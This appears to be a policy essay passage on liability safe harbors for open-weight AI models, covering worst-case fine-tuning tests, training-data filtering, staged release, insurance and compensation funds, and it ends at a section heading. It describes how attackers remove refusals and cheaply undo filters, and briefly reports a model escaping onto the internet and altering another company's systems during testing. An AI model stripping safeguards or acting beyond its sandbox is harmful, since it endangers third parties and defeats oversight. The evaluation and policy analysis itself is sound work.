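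Capability thresholds adapt better to all these changes, but the result depends on who assesses the model. A court can check a compute figure against invoices and training logs. Under the limited duty exemption, the developer chose how to show that its model was safe, and could rely on a comparison with another exempt model. If that model was exempted by mistake, weaker models could have been wrongly exempted by comparison with it. The penalty of perjury would have discouraged developers from lying, but probably not from being too optimistic about their models.

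### Revising the line and testing below it

The usual reply is that governments can revise the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without the full Parliament's approval. The final version of SB 1047 required a state agency to update the compute figures every year from 2027, but did not let it change the dollar amounts. The agency could effectively raise the threshold but not lower it, because a newly trained model had to exceed both the compute and the dollar figure. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would have covered no additional models until a training run of that size cost over $100 million, and at Clark's price it cost $7 million.

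SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. This process is slower, but a legislature has good reason to keep control of a threshold that determines who can sue.

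Lowering a safe harbor's threshold would raise the same question as decertifying a model, namely whether the developer keeps its protection for copies that people already have. If it does, people injured later bear the losses from the original threshold having been too high.

Outside testing is a better answer to the problem of self-assessment. A state could use compute as a first filter and still require an independent test from any developer that wanted immunity, including one below the threshold. The testers would need to fine-tune the model themselves, as SB 1047's definition of hazardous capability assumed experts would. They could detect abilities gained through distillation, but they couldn't anticipate every technique invented after release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that evaluations are too likely to miss unknown risks to be the main trigger for regulation,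 but are useful for setting the compute threshold.

To spare startups and nonprofits the cost of testing, a legislature can exempt them from reports and audits without giving them immunity. SB 1047 would have done this. If the legislature sets the threshold in the wrong place, the state gets less information about A's model, but D still has a $4 million claim.

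## Conditions that fit weights anyone can copy and alter

Many of the usual safe-harbor conditions stop protecting people from harm once someone else has downloaded the model. A legislature that wants developers to do safety work in return for liability protection, and not merely stay below a threshold, needs conditions that still reduce harm after the download.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort safety measures in roughly this way in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of the team work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specializes in AI safety, and the rest at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. They started with a general risk framework for advanced AI and identified measures that work only while the developer controls access, including checking customers' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where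 the model runs. They mainly recommend doing more before release and expecting more from hosting sites and from businesses that build on the model.

### What survives copying

| Condition | When A meets it | What is left once B has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before publication | The findings, if the test covered altered versions |
| Filtering the training data | Before publication | A gap in the model's knowledge, until someone fills it |
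| Staged access | Before publication | Whatever A learned from the early users |
| Documentation | At publication | The information, though B may not pass it on |
| Safety filters supplied with the weights | At publication | Some help for honest users, but B can leave the filters out |
| Monitoring | After publication | Public signs only, such as altered versions on hosting sites |
| Updates | After publication | A corrected version that B is free to ignore |
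| Withdrawal | After publication | Fewer new downloads, while existing copies keep working |

Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI used staged access for its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until the weights are published, a developer can still fix the model or cancel the release.

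Conditions that need continuing control still have some use. A can search hosting sites for altered versions of its model, and researchers have developed ways to trace an altered version to its original. People can defeat these methods with some effort, but the methods could help D prove that C used a version of A's model. A safe harbor could fairly require A to take such steps, as long as it doesn't require A to monitor or recall private copies.

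### Testing the version that B might make

Safety reports on open models have often measured how reliably the published model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a determined attacker will alter the model first. In their tests, the published model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. After they trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, the copy scored above the human experts' baseline. The first score alone might mislead a court into concluding that the model knew nothing about the subject.

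B could also weaken the safeguards by accident while building medical software. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made a model less safe.

A worst-case test measures the most that someone with a given amount of skill and money could get out of the weights. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to try, or how much damage they would do.

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to make copies of the model as capable as it could in biology or cybersecurity. The team compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level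 of danger. It also compared the biology copy with three open-weight models from other developers.

In biology, the altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open model. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High.

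A better-equipped attacker might have done more, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and they didn't restore the material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. That many tries may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system. A legislature that required worst-case tests would therefore have to specify the attacker's resources and the number of attempts.

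The budget could also help settle whether A's tests count when B's version harms D. If B spent $500 removing the refusals, a test that simulated $1 million of further training in effect covered B's version, and A should be able to rely on it. If B spent $20 million teaching the model to attack networks, the test didn't cover B's version. Ordinary negligence law would then apply, and B's huge investment would itself give A a good defense.

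### Filtering the training data

Besides testing for a danger, developers can try to prevent it by removing material on a dangerous subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one test of threat-related biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search.

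Later work has made filtering more effective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up as one trained with filtering alone.

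These multiples amount to small sums of money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyze proteins. This lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, but about $80 of computing time restored it even in the largest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data and knew how to use it. Even if suppression raised that cost twentyfold, it would be only about $2,000. Most of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of finding the data and expertise.

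Filtering can also fail from the start. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on whole fields of science than on niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction. If a condition only required A to filter its data, A could meet it with a filter that did nothing, so A should have to show that the filtering had an effect.

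### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of a model's training than biology knowledge because much of it is also useful for writing and defending software. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had found that the model was getting better at hacking as a by-product of its other training.

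Moonshot measured the effect by having the model exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts scored 90.5% and the released model scored 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The scores don't show how much of the 9.5-point reduction would last if B trained the model further.

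K3.1 Pro is an altered version of K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Government institutes had examined K3 three months earlier, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall in that study, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. A court that relied on such a score would have badly underestimated what someone could build from K3. A large company or a government could pay for as much training as Moonshot did, though few other downstream modifiers could.

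### Who runs the test and what counts as passing

OpenAI designed the gpt-oss test, ran most of it and judged the result. A developer knows its model well and often has the best tools for improving it, so its test will be demanding if it makes a sincere effort. But it also wants to release the model, and a halfhearted simulated attack will produce a reassuring score.

An outside tester has less reason to go easy on the model if its income doesn't depend on the developer. It would need the weights before publication, enough computing power to train them further, and good enough security to keep them from leaking. Government institutes such as those that tested K3, or private evaluators approved by a state, could do the testing. If the tester's training methods are weaker than the developer's, the developer could be required to share its own or to do the training under supervision.

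Open weights provide a further check, because anyone can repeat the test after release. If A reported a score of 20% and independent researchers easily reached 70%, A could lose its protection for later injuries. Losing protection then would be too late to stop the release, but the risk of it would give A a reason to test honestly.

The pass mark is harder to settle. In biology, OpenAI's High level means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. That is a sensible threshold for deciding whether a release risks a catastrophe. But if passing that test protected A from every kind of claim, D would lose a $10 million case over C's cyberattack, which had nothing to do with biology. The protection should cover only the types of harm that the test measured, and only at the scale for which the legislature set the pass mark.

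Nobody has shown what hacking score corresponds to an acceptable risk of a $10 million loss. The scores are also imprecise. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some tests, so a cautious legislature could require the top of a model's margin of error to fall below the limit. Tse and colleagues would set a lower limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer can't add safeguards later.

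### Comparison with models already available

Some people would judge A's release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. Garcia and colleagues recommend comparing open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as the internet. If C could have downloaded an equally capable model from someone else, stopping A would not have helped D. Moonshot reasoned similarly when it told reporters that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so K3.1 Pro's 81% did not raise the best score available from open weights.

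This is a good reason not to hold A responsible for dangers that its release didn't increase. But if every developer may match or slightly exceed the best existing model, the permitted level will keep rising. Suppose the best open model scores 40% and each new release may score up to three points more. After ten releases, the best score could reach 70% without any release breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

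Other open-weight models are a fairer comparison for a new open model than closed ones, because the company behind a closed model can suspend an attacker's account. An open model with a slightly lower score may therefore still be more useful to C. According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by noting that it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. When comparing two open models, the developer should test altered versions of both. OpenAI altered only its own model, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

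A safe harbor should set an absolute risk threshold. It doesn't need a threshold for marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models pose, because a developer can already raise that point when defending a negligence claim. Comparing a model with existing ones is more useful for deciding how much testing to require. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standard tests for one that matches them, and simplified tests for one well behind.

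### The case for government review

If government already reviewed models before release, a safe harbor could use the results. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy argued in August 2026 that the federal review program should stop excluding open-weight models. MacCarthy sees publishing weights as a business decision that doesn't make a model safer. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less. The case for reviewing open-weight models is even stronger than this example suggests, because a review after publication can't change the outcome.

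MacCarthy would back the reviews with a ban on models that fail. Bad actors could still get copies, but the government could order hosting sites and cloud companies to stop offering the models, which would deter most ordinary users. A ban would work much better before the weights were public than afterward. MacCarthy replies to skeptics that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, though a company can cut off a customer who does that through its API.

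The current program would make a poor basis for a safe harbor even if it covered open weights, because so little about it is public. A developer couldn't challenge a secret test, and a judge couldn't tell which harms the test had covered. A legislature would have to require reviewers to publish their methods and results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### The cost for small developers

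Small developers could object that they can't afford these tests. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a computing budget of at least $1 million, and a nonprofit that spent $500,000 training its model can't spend twice as much testing it. A safe harbor that required such tests would protect the largest companies but leave the nonprofit exposed to liability, even if its model were much less dangerous.

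Filtering is a smaller problem. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training did. It ran on 80 advanced chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost around $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The staff time needed to build a good filter could easily cost more.

Worst-case tests also cost less for smaller models, because further training takes less computing power. For a model well behind the leading ones, a tester could start by removing the refusals and running standard tests, then stop if the scores were far below the threshold. Someone who adapts an existing open model could rely on the original tests and repeat only the parts that the changes might affect.

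A publicly funded test is probably the best option for a small developer whose model might be dangerous. Giving the simulated attacker a smaller budget because the developer is small would make little sense, since a real attacker can spend as much on a nonprofit's model as on a large company's. A developer that still couldn't meet the safe harbor's conditions could publish its model under ordinary negligence law.

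### A sample set of conditions

The conditions below would suit a developer that wants protection from one type of claim, such as claims over cyberattacks. B would have to meet them separately to get protection for its own version. The 60-day period is only an example.

| Condition | Is there evidence that it works? |
|---|---|
| Before release, an independent tester measures the worst version that an attacker could make with a stated budget and number of attempts. | Some. Wallace and colleagues showed that developers can run such tests and that the tests find abilities hidden by refusals. Nobody knows how well the scores predict real harm. |
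| The worst version scores below a fixed pass mark for that type of harm, whatever other models can do. | None for any particular pass mark. |
| The developer filters dangerous material from the training data and shows that this lowered the model's abilities. | Good for removing biological knowledge from small models, but weaker for hacking. Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect is cheap to undo. |
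| For at least 60 days before publishing the weights, the developer offers only hosted or restricted access and fixes what it finds. | Little. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, but nobody has measured how much harm such a delay prevents. |
| The developer publishes the test methods and results with the weights, except for details that would help an attacker. | Some. Outsiders can repeat the tests and expose false results, but there is no measured effect on injuries. |
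| After release, the developer checks major hosting sites for dangerous altered versions, asks the sites to remove them and warns users. | Little. Removal stops some casual users but doesn't affect existing copies. |

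## Damage caps, insurance and compensation funds

A legislature can limit how much a developer that meets a safe harbor's conditions has to pay, while leaving the victim's claim intact. This is an alternative to giving the developer immunity or a presumption. The legislature can also require the developer to carry insurance, or create a fund that pays victims what the developer doesn't. A $100 million cap would not affect D's $10 million claim against A if D were the only victim. Caps matter when a model causes a loss far larger than its developer expected to pay.

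Congress has built three systems along these lines, for nuclear power, vaccines and anti-terrorism technology.

### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it believed utilities and reactor suppliers wouldn't commercialize nuclear power without limits on their liability. If a reactor releases radiation that harms people nearby, the operator's own insurance pays first. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant site must have $500 million of private coverage, which cost an average of about $1.5 million in 2025. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. They owe this money only after an accident, so they don't have to set it aside in advance.

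A 5% surcharge on the shared layer brings the ceiling on the nuclear industry's liability to about $16.3 billion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. If damages exceed that, Congress has to consider further compensation, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, and collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

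In return for a cap on damages, reactor owners take on all liability to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radioactive material, they must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims generally don't have to prove negligence.

The largest set of claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, including litigation costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. This shows that the first layer can pay modest claims quickly. No accident has used the shared layer, so nobody knows how well the industry would pay large claims.

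Critics call the ceiling an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American limit for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims a source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

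### Vaccines

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it worried that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. A $0.75 tax on each dose of a covered vaccine funds the program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, and a judicial officer called a special master decides it.

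The petitioner doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official table and appeared within the listed time, the petitioner doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, but not punitive damages. The award for a death is $250,000. The program can also pay the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails, as long as it was reasonable and made in good faith.

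The injured person generally can't sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until the program decides the petition or 240 days pass without a decision. Someone who rejects the program's decision can then sue, but the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects.

By August 2026 the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated almost exactly half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it. Petitioners had received about $5 billion, or roughly $378,000 per award, and another $650 million had gone mostly to lawyers. The main complaint is delay. The law allows only eight special masters to decide petitions, more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and a decision takes two to three years on average.

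A compensation fund can also exist but rarely pay. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate program that accompanies the PREP Act's immunity. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the program had decided 8,004 claims, denying 7,855 and paying 90. A legislature that gave AI developers immunity and offered a fund as the substitute would therefore need to specify who qualifies and what they must prove.

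D may not be able to show whose model C used, whereas most vaccine petitioners have medical records that show which vaccine they received. A fund that the whole industry paid for could ease this problem by requiring D to show only that C used some covered model.

### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act. A company that sells a product such as a bomb detector can ask the Department of Homeland Security to designate the product under the act. The department considers whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether the seller would keep the product off the market without liability protection.

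If the Department of Homeland Security designates the product, it decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The seller's total liability for an act of terrorism can't exceed that amount. Victims can't get punitive damages, and a court must subtract from their damages any compensation they receive from other sources. The department can also certify products that pass a closer review, which gives the seller a higher level of protection. The seller of a certified product is presumed to have a complete defense, and a victim can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

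Unlike the nuclear and vaccine laws, the SAFETY Act provides no second source of compensation. If a designated product contributes to a $300 million loss and the required insurance is $50 million, the victims share $50 million from the seller.

The SAFETY Act has almost no record of payments to judge it by. The best-known case followed the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, when a gunman in an MGM Resorts hotel killed 58 people. MGM sued hundreds of victims, asking federal courts to declare that it wasn't liable. Its security contractor had a SAFETY Act certification, and The Nevada Independent reported that MGM claimed the same protection as a "downstream user." Brian Finch, a lawyer interviewed in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, thought MGM read the act much too broadly. The government also hadn't designated the shooting an act of terrorism.

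MGM dropped the suits after agreeing to a settlement of up to $800 million, so no court decided who was right. JD Supra reported no other known case in which a company had raised certification as a defense. The main criticism of the act is therefore that its scope is unclear. An AI law with the same gap would encourage companies to claim protection granted to others.

A couldn't use the SAFETY Act for a general-purpose model, because the act covers only technology meant specifically to counter terrorism. Copying its formula for AI would also be risky, because a lower insurance requirement would lower A's liability. Under the act, the department can't require more insurance than sellers can buy at prices that don't unreasonably distort the price of the product. A model that A gives away has no price, so A could argue that almost any premium would distort it.

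### Proposals for AI

The nuclear system has had the most influence on proposals for AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be capped, developers would have to insure against it, and victims could sue only the developer.

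Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what anyone can collect from a developer. Victims would therefore get more under a liability cap than under unlimited liability if the cap were well above what the developer owns and insurance covered the difference. The rule that victims can sue only the developer is harder to defend for open weights, because it would protect a company that had removed the model's safeguards, even if that company were large and could afford to pay.

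A later article by the same author, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends an insurance mandate with these terms:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to specified catastrophes.
- Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more.
- The policy couldn't exclude harms that insurers usually refuse to cover, such as those from biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.
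- A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurance company that it owned and that insured nobody else.

The mandate is meant to prevent disasters as much as to pay for them. Trout expects it to produce a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures, who would then have a reason to check on one another. Nuclear operators have a similar mutual, and a related industry body inspects their plants. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would probably benefit from such a mandate, though according to the article, the company didn't fund the research.

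*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. The group includes employees of insurers and AI companies, not all of whom endorse every claim. The paper suggests a mutual for frontier developers, with catastrophe bonds to raise more money. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster happens. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer responsible, the rest of the industry could cover the remaining liability. Government would pay for losses beyond what the industry could bear, and could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums in return.

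Trout and colleagues describe government as the third layer of the nuclear system, but the Price-Anderson Act only commits Congress to consider paying more. An AI law would need to include a firmer commitment for victims to be able to rely on government money.

The insurance now on sale has much lower limits. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists AI liability policies with limits of $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from AIUC, and notes that other insurers are writing exclusions for anything involving AI. Either policy would be large enough for D's claim, if A could persuade the insurer to cover published weights, but neither would cover much of the loss from a catastrophe.

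In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all the catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims would have a stronger claim, but they could still collect only what the developer and its insurers had.

### A $1 billion loss

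Suppose A has $200 million in assets, no debts and no insurance. B removes the safeguards from A's model, and an attack using B's version causes $1 billion of damage. The victims sue A and win. For simplicity, assume the lawsuit costs nothing.

| Rule | A pays | Others pay | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $200 million | Nothing | $200 million, or 20% of the loss |
| $100 million cap | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million, or 10% |
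| $100 million cap and an industry fund of $900 million | $100 million | $900 million | $1 billion, or 100% |

Under full liability, the victims bear $800 million of losses because A can't pay for them. The cap alone leaves them worse off by the $100 million that A keeps. With the fund they recover everything, but they would also do so without the cap if A paid everything it owned and the fund covered the remaining $800 million. The cap in effect transfers $100 million of A's bill to whoever pays into the fund.

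The victims must also prove that A was careless. If they have a 40% chance of doing so, their expected recovery is $80 million under full liability, $40 million under the cap and $400 million with the fund. It rises to the full $1 billion only if they can claim from both A and the fund without proving fault, as in the vaccine program.

A cap can also discourage precautions. Suppose a $3 million test would reduce the chance of this disaster by two percentage points, and the victims would be certain to win. The test prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so A should run it. Under full liability, the test saves A an expected $4 million, so A has reason to pay for it. Under the cap, it saves A only $2 million, so A would do better to skip it.

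The fund doesn't solve this problem if A contributes the same amount whether or not it runs the test. Trout makes this criticism of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A legislature could make the test a condition of the cap. It could also require insurance for the whole $1 billion. The test would then save the insurer $20 million, so the insurer could offer A a discount of more than $3 million for running it.

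But A may not be able to afford that much insurance. Trout expects that without a mandate, insurers will refuse catastrophic AI coverage, weaken it with exclusions, or charge more than 10% of the policy limit. For a $1 billion policy, that is over $100 million, half of everything A owns. At typical cyber insurance rates of 0.05% to 0.5%, the same policy would cost between $500,000 and $5 million. The price therefore mostly determines whether a mandate is a reasonable condition or effectively bans small releasers.

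### Who would pay for free models

Vaccine makers can add the $0.75 tax to the price of each dose, but A has no price to add it to. The nearest equivalent would be a charge on downloads. A $0.75 charge on a model with three million downloads a month, about as many as gpt-oss-120b had, would raise $27 million a year. Filling a $900 million fund from that model alone would take 33 years. People could also avoid the charge by copying the weights from one another.

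Charging the companies that earn money from AI would be more practical. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. A levy of less than a quarter of one percent on that spending would raise $900 million in a year. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the industry as a whole could afford the fund. A nonprofit that rented computing power would pay a little through higher prices.

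The developers of closed models would object that they were insuring a competitor's free product, whose copies nobody can control. Proponents answer that a disaster would hurt every frontier company, much as Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation, so companies that share the bill have a reason to press careless members to improve. This argument is more convincing for a mutual insurer that can refuse a member or raise its premium than for a tax, which gives the payers no say over what open-weight developers publish.

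If money were collected after a disaster, as the nuclear industry would do, developers would not have to set aside $900 million in advance. Ten developers sharing the cost equally would each owe $90 million. But a reactor owner has a license and a power plant to lose if it doesn't pay, while an AI startup might have closed before payment is due. To reduce that risk, a legislature could require developers to post security, such as a bank guarantee, before they release a model.

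Trout partly avoids the problem of small developers by limiting the insurance mandate to a few frontier companies. This spares startups the premiums, but it provides nothing for people harmed by a model from a developer outside that group. A fund could cover those victims even if the developer had never contributed, but larger companies would then be paying for harm caused by smaller ones they don't supervise.

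### Foreign releasers

A Chinese developer that publishes weights and has no American assets can ignore a bill from an American fund. A levy on infrastructure wouldn't reach it either if it trained the model in China. The fund could instead charge businesses within reach of American law, such as hosting sites, cloud companies that run the model for customers, and large companies that build it into their products. These businesses could avoid the charge by choosing a model from a developer that pays into the fund. Someone who ran a private copy would still pay nothing.

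A fund would also have to decide whether to compensate people harmed by foreign models. If it excluded them, D's compensation would depend on which model C happened to download. But covering them would make American companies pay for their foreign competitors' mistakes and give foreign developers even less reason to contribute.

Governments could agree to share the cost, as they have for nuclear accidents. Under an international convention that took effect in 2015, member countries add to the compensation that each national system pays. For an accident in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the added amount at up to about $57 million, which is small compared with the national ceiling of $16.3 billion. A 2007 law requires American nuclear suppliers to cover the country's contributions, but in February 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the formula for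 dividing them among suppliers. An AI agreement would have to include China to cover most of the leading open-weight models.

### Pricing a model that nobody can monitor

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there is no history of catastrophic AI losses. Trout replies that insurers have handled this before by modeling how an accident might happen. The specialist nuclear insurer has its engineers inspect each plant and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought of, as terrorism coverage showed in 2001. Many experts have already warned about AI catastrophes, so insurers at least know what to model.

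For AI, Trout and colleagues would use safety test results in place of loss records. They also want insurers to work with model providers and cloud companies to track how customers use AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates expected losses from an AI agent's observed behavior, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose. A company that runs its own model can supply all this information, but a developer whose open-weight model is run by others can supply only the test results.

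An insurer could still commission a worst-case test before release, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b, and base A's premium on the result. Trout and colleagues suggest that government could also share summary scores from classified tests, for example of how much a model helps with biological weapons. Neither kind of evidence requires monitoring private copies, but the insurer would still have to guess how many people will misuse the model.

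The larger difficulty is that the insurer can do little after A releases its weights. If it finds a new danger in a hosted model, it can threaten to cancel the policy unless the company fixes the problem. That threat achieves little once the weights are public, so the insurer would have to charge in advance for any danger it might discover later. Trout also notes that insurers have more trouble reducing losses caused by criminals, and criminal misuse is the main concern with altered weights.

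The coverage is harder still to price because harm can occur long after release. Many liability policies cover only claims that victims make while the policy is in force, so A would have to keep buying insurance for as long as copies circulate. Other policies cover harm that occurs during their term even if victims claim later, and these have left insurers paying for asbestos injuries decades afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's bill would limit a releaser's strict liability to harm within five years of release. An insurer could price a five-year policy more easily than an indefinite one, and A could pay for it once, before publishing. But the weights would still be available after five years, and victims of later harm would have only their ordinary claims against A.

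## Whether conditional protection becomes a blanket shield

Critics of immunities and complete defenses argue that developers can meet the conditions so easily that these protections would be a blanket shield in practice, leaving injured people with almost nothing to collect. Damages caps and compensation funds still leave them some compensation.

The objection combines several claims, and a bill can have one of these faults without the others:

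- The conditions are only paperwork.
- Only proof of intent defeats the protection.
- The protection reaches deployers and users who did nothing to earn it.
- Developers have no reason to take more care than the last check required.
- Courts or legislatures widen the protection later.

### The committee's case against SB 813

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the objection most fully in April 2025, when SB 813 would still have made a certificate a complete defense to everything except intentional misconduct. The committee argued that liability compensates injured people and gives everyone else a reason to be careful. Immunity removes that reason and leaves victims to bear losses they aren't responsible for.

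In the committee's self-driving example, a pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the developer of the certified software or from the fleet owner that had noticed its dangers. The certifier might lose its state approval, but the family would receive no money from that. The committee thought the only party left to sue might be the attorney general, for having approved the certifier.

The committee also considered companion chatbots. Another bill, SB 243, would let people sue over harm from them. If a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, SB 813 would have restricted the family's claim, largely removing the right to sue that SB 243 would create.

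The advocacy groups' example of an armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane also showed a timing problem. The developer would have kept its defense unless the certifier had finished withdrawing its approval, even if the withdrawal had begun and the attorney general had already moved against the certifier.

The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already give weight to a good standard and disregard a bad one, whereas SB 813 would have required them to honor both.

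The committee was comparing certification with negligence law that works well. Certification compares better for open weights, because D may never be able to trace C's attack to A's model, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make A very careful. A certifier that insisted on testing the model with its safeguards removed might lead A to take more precautions than the courts would. Strict certification could therefore partly solve the incentive problem, but it would not compensate D, who would still bear the $10 million loss.

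Older liability protections give some idea of how conditions and exceptions hold up in court.

### Section 230: no conditions to enforce

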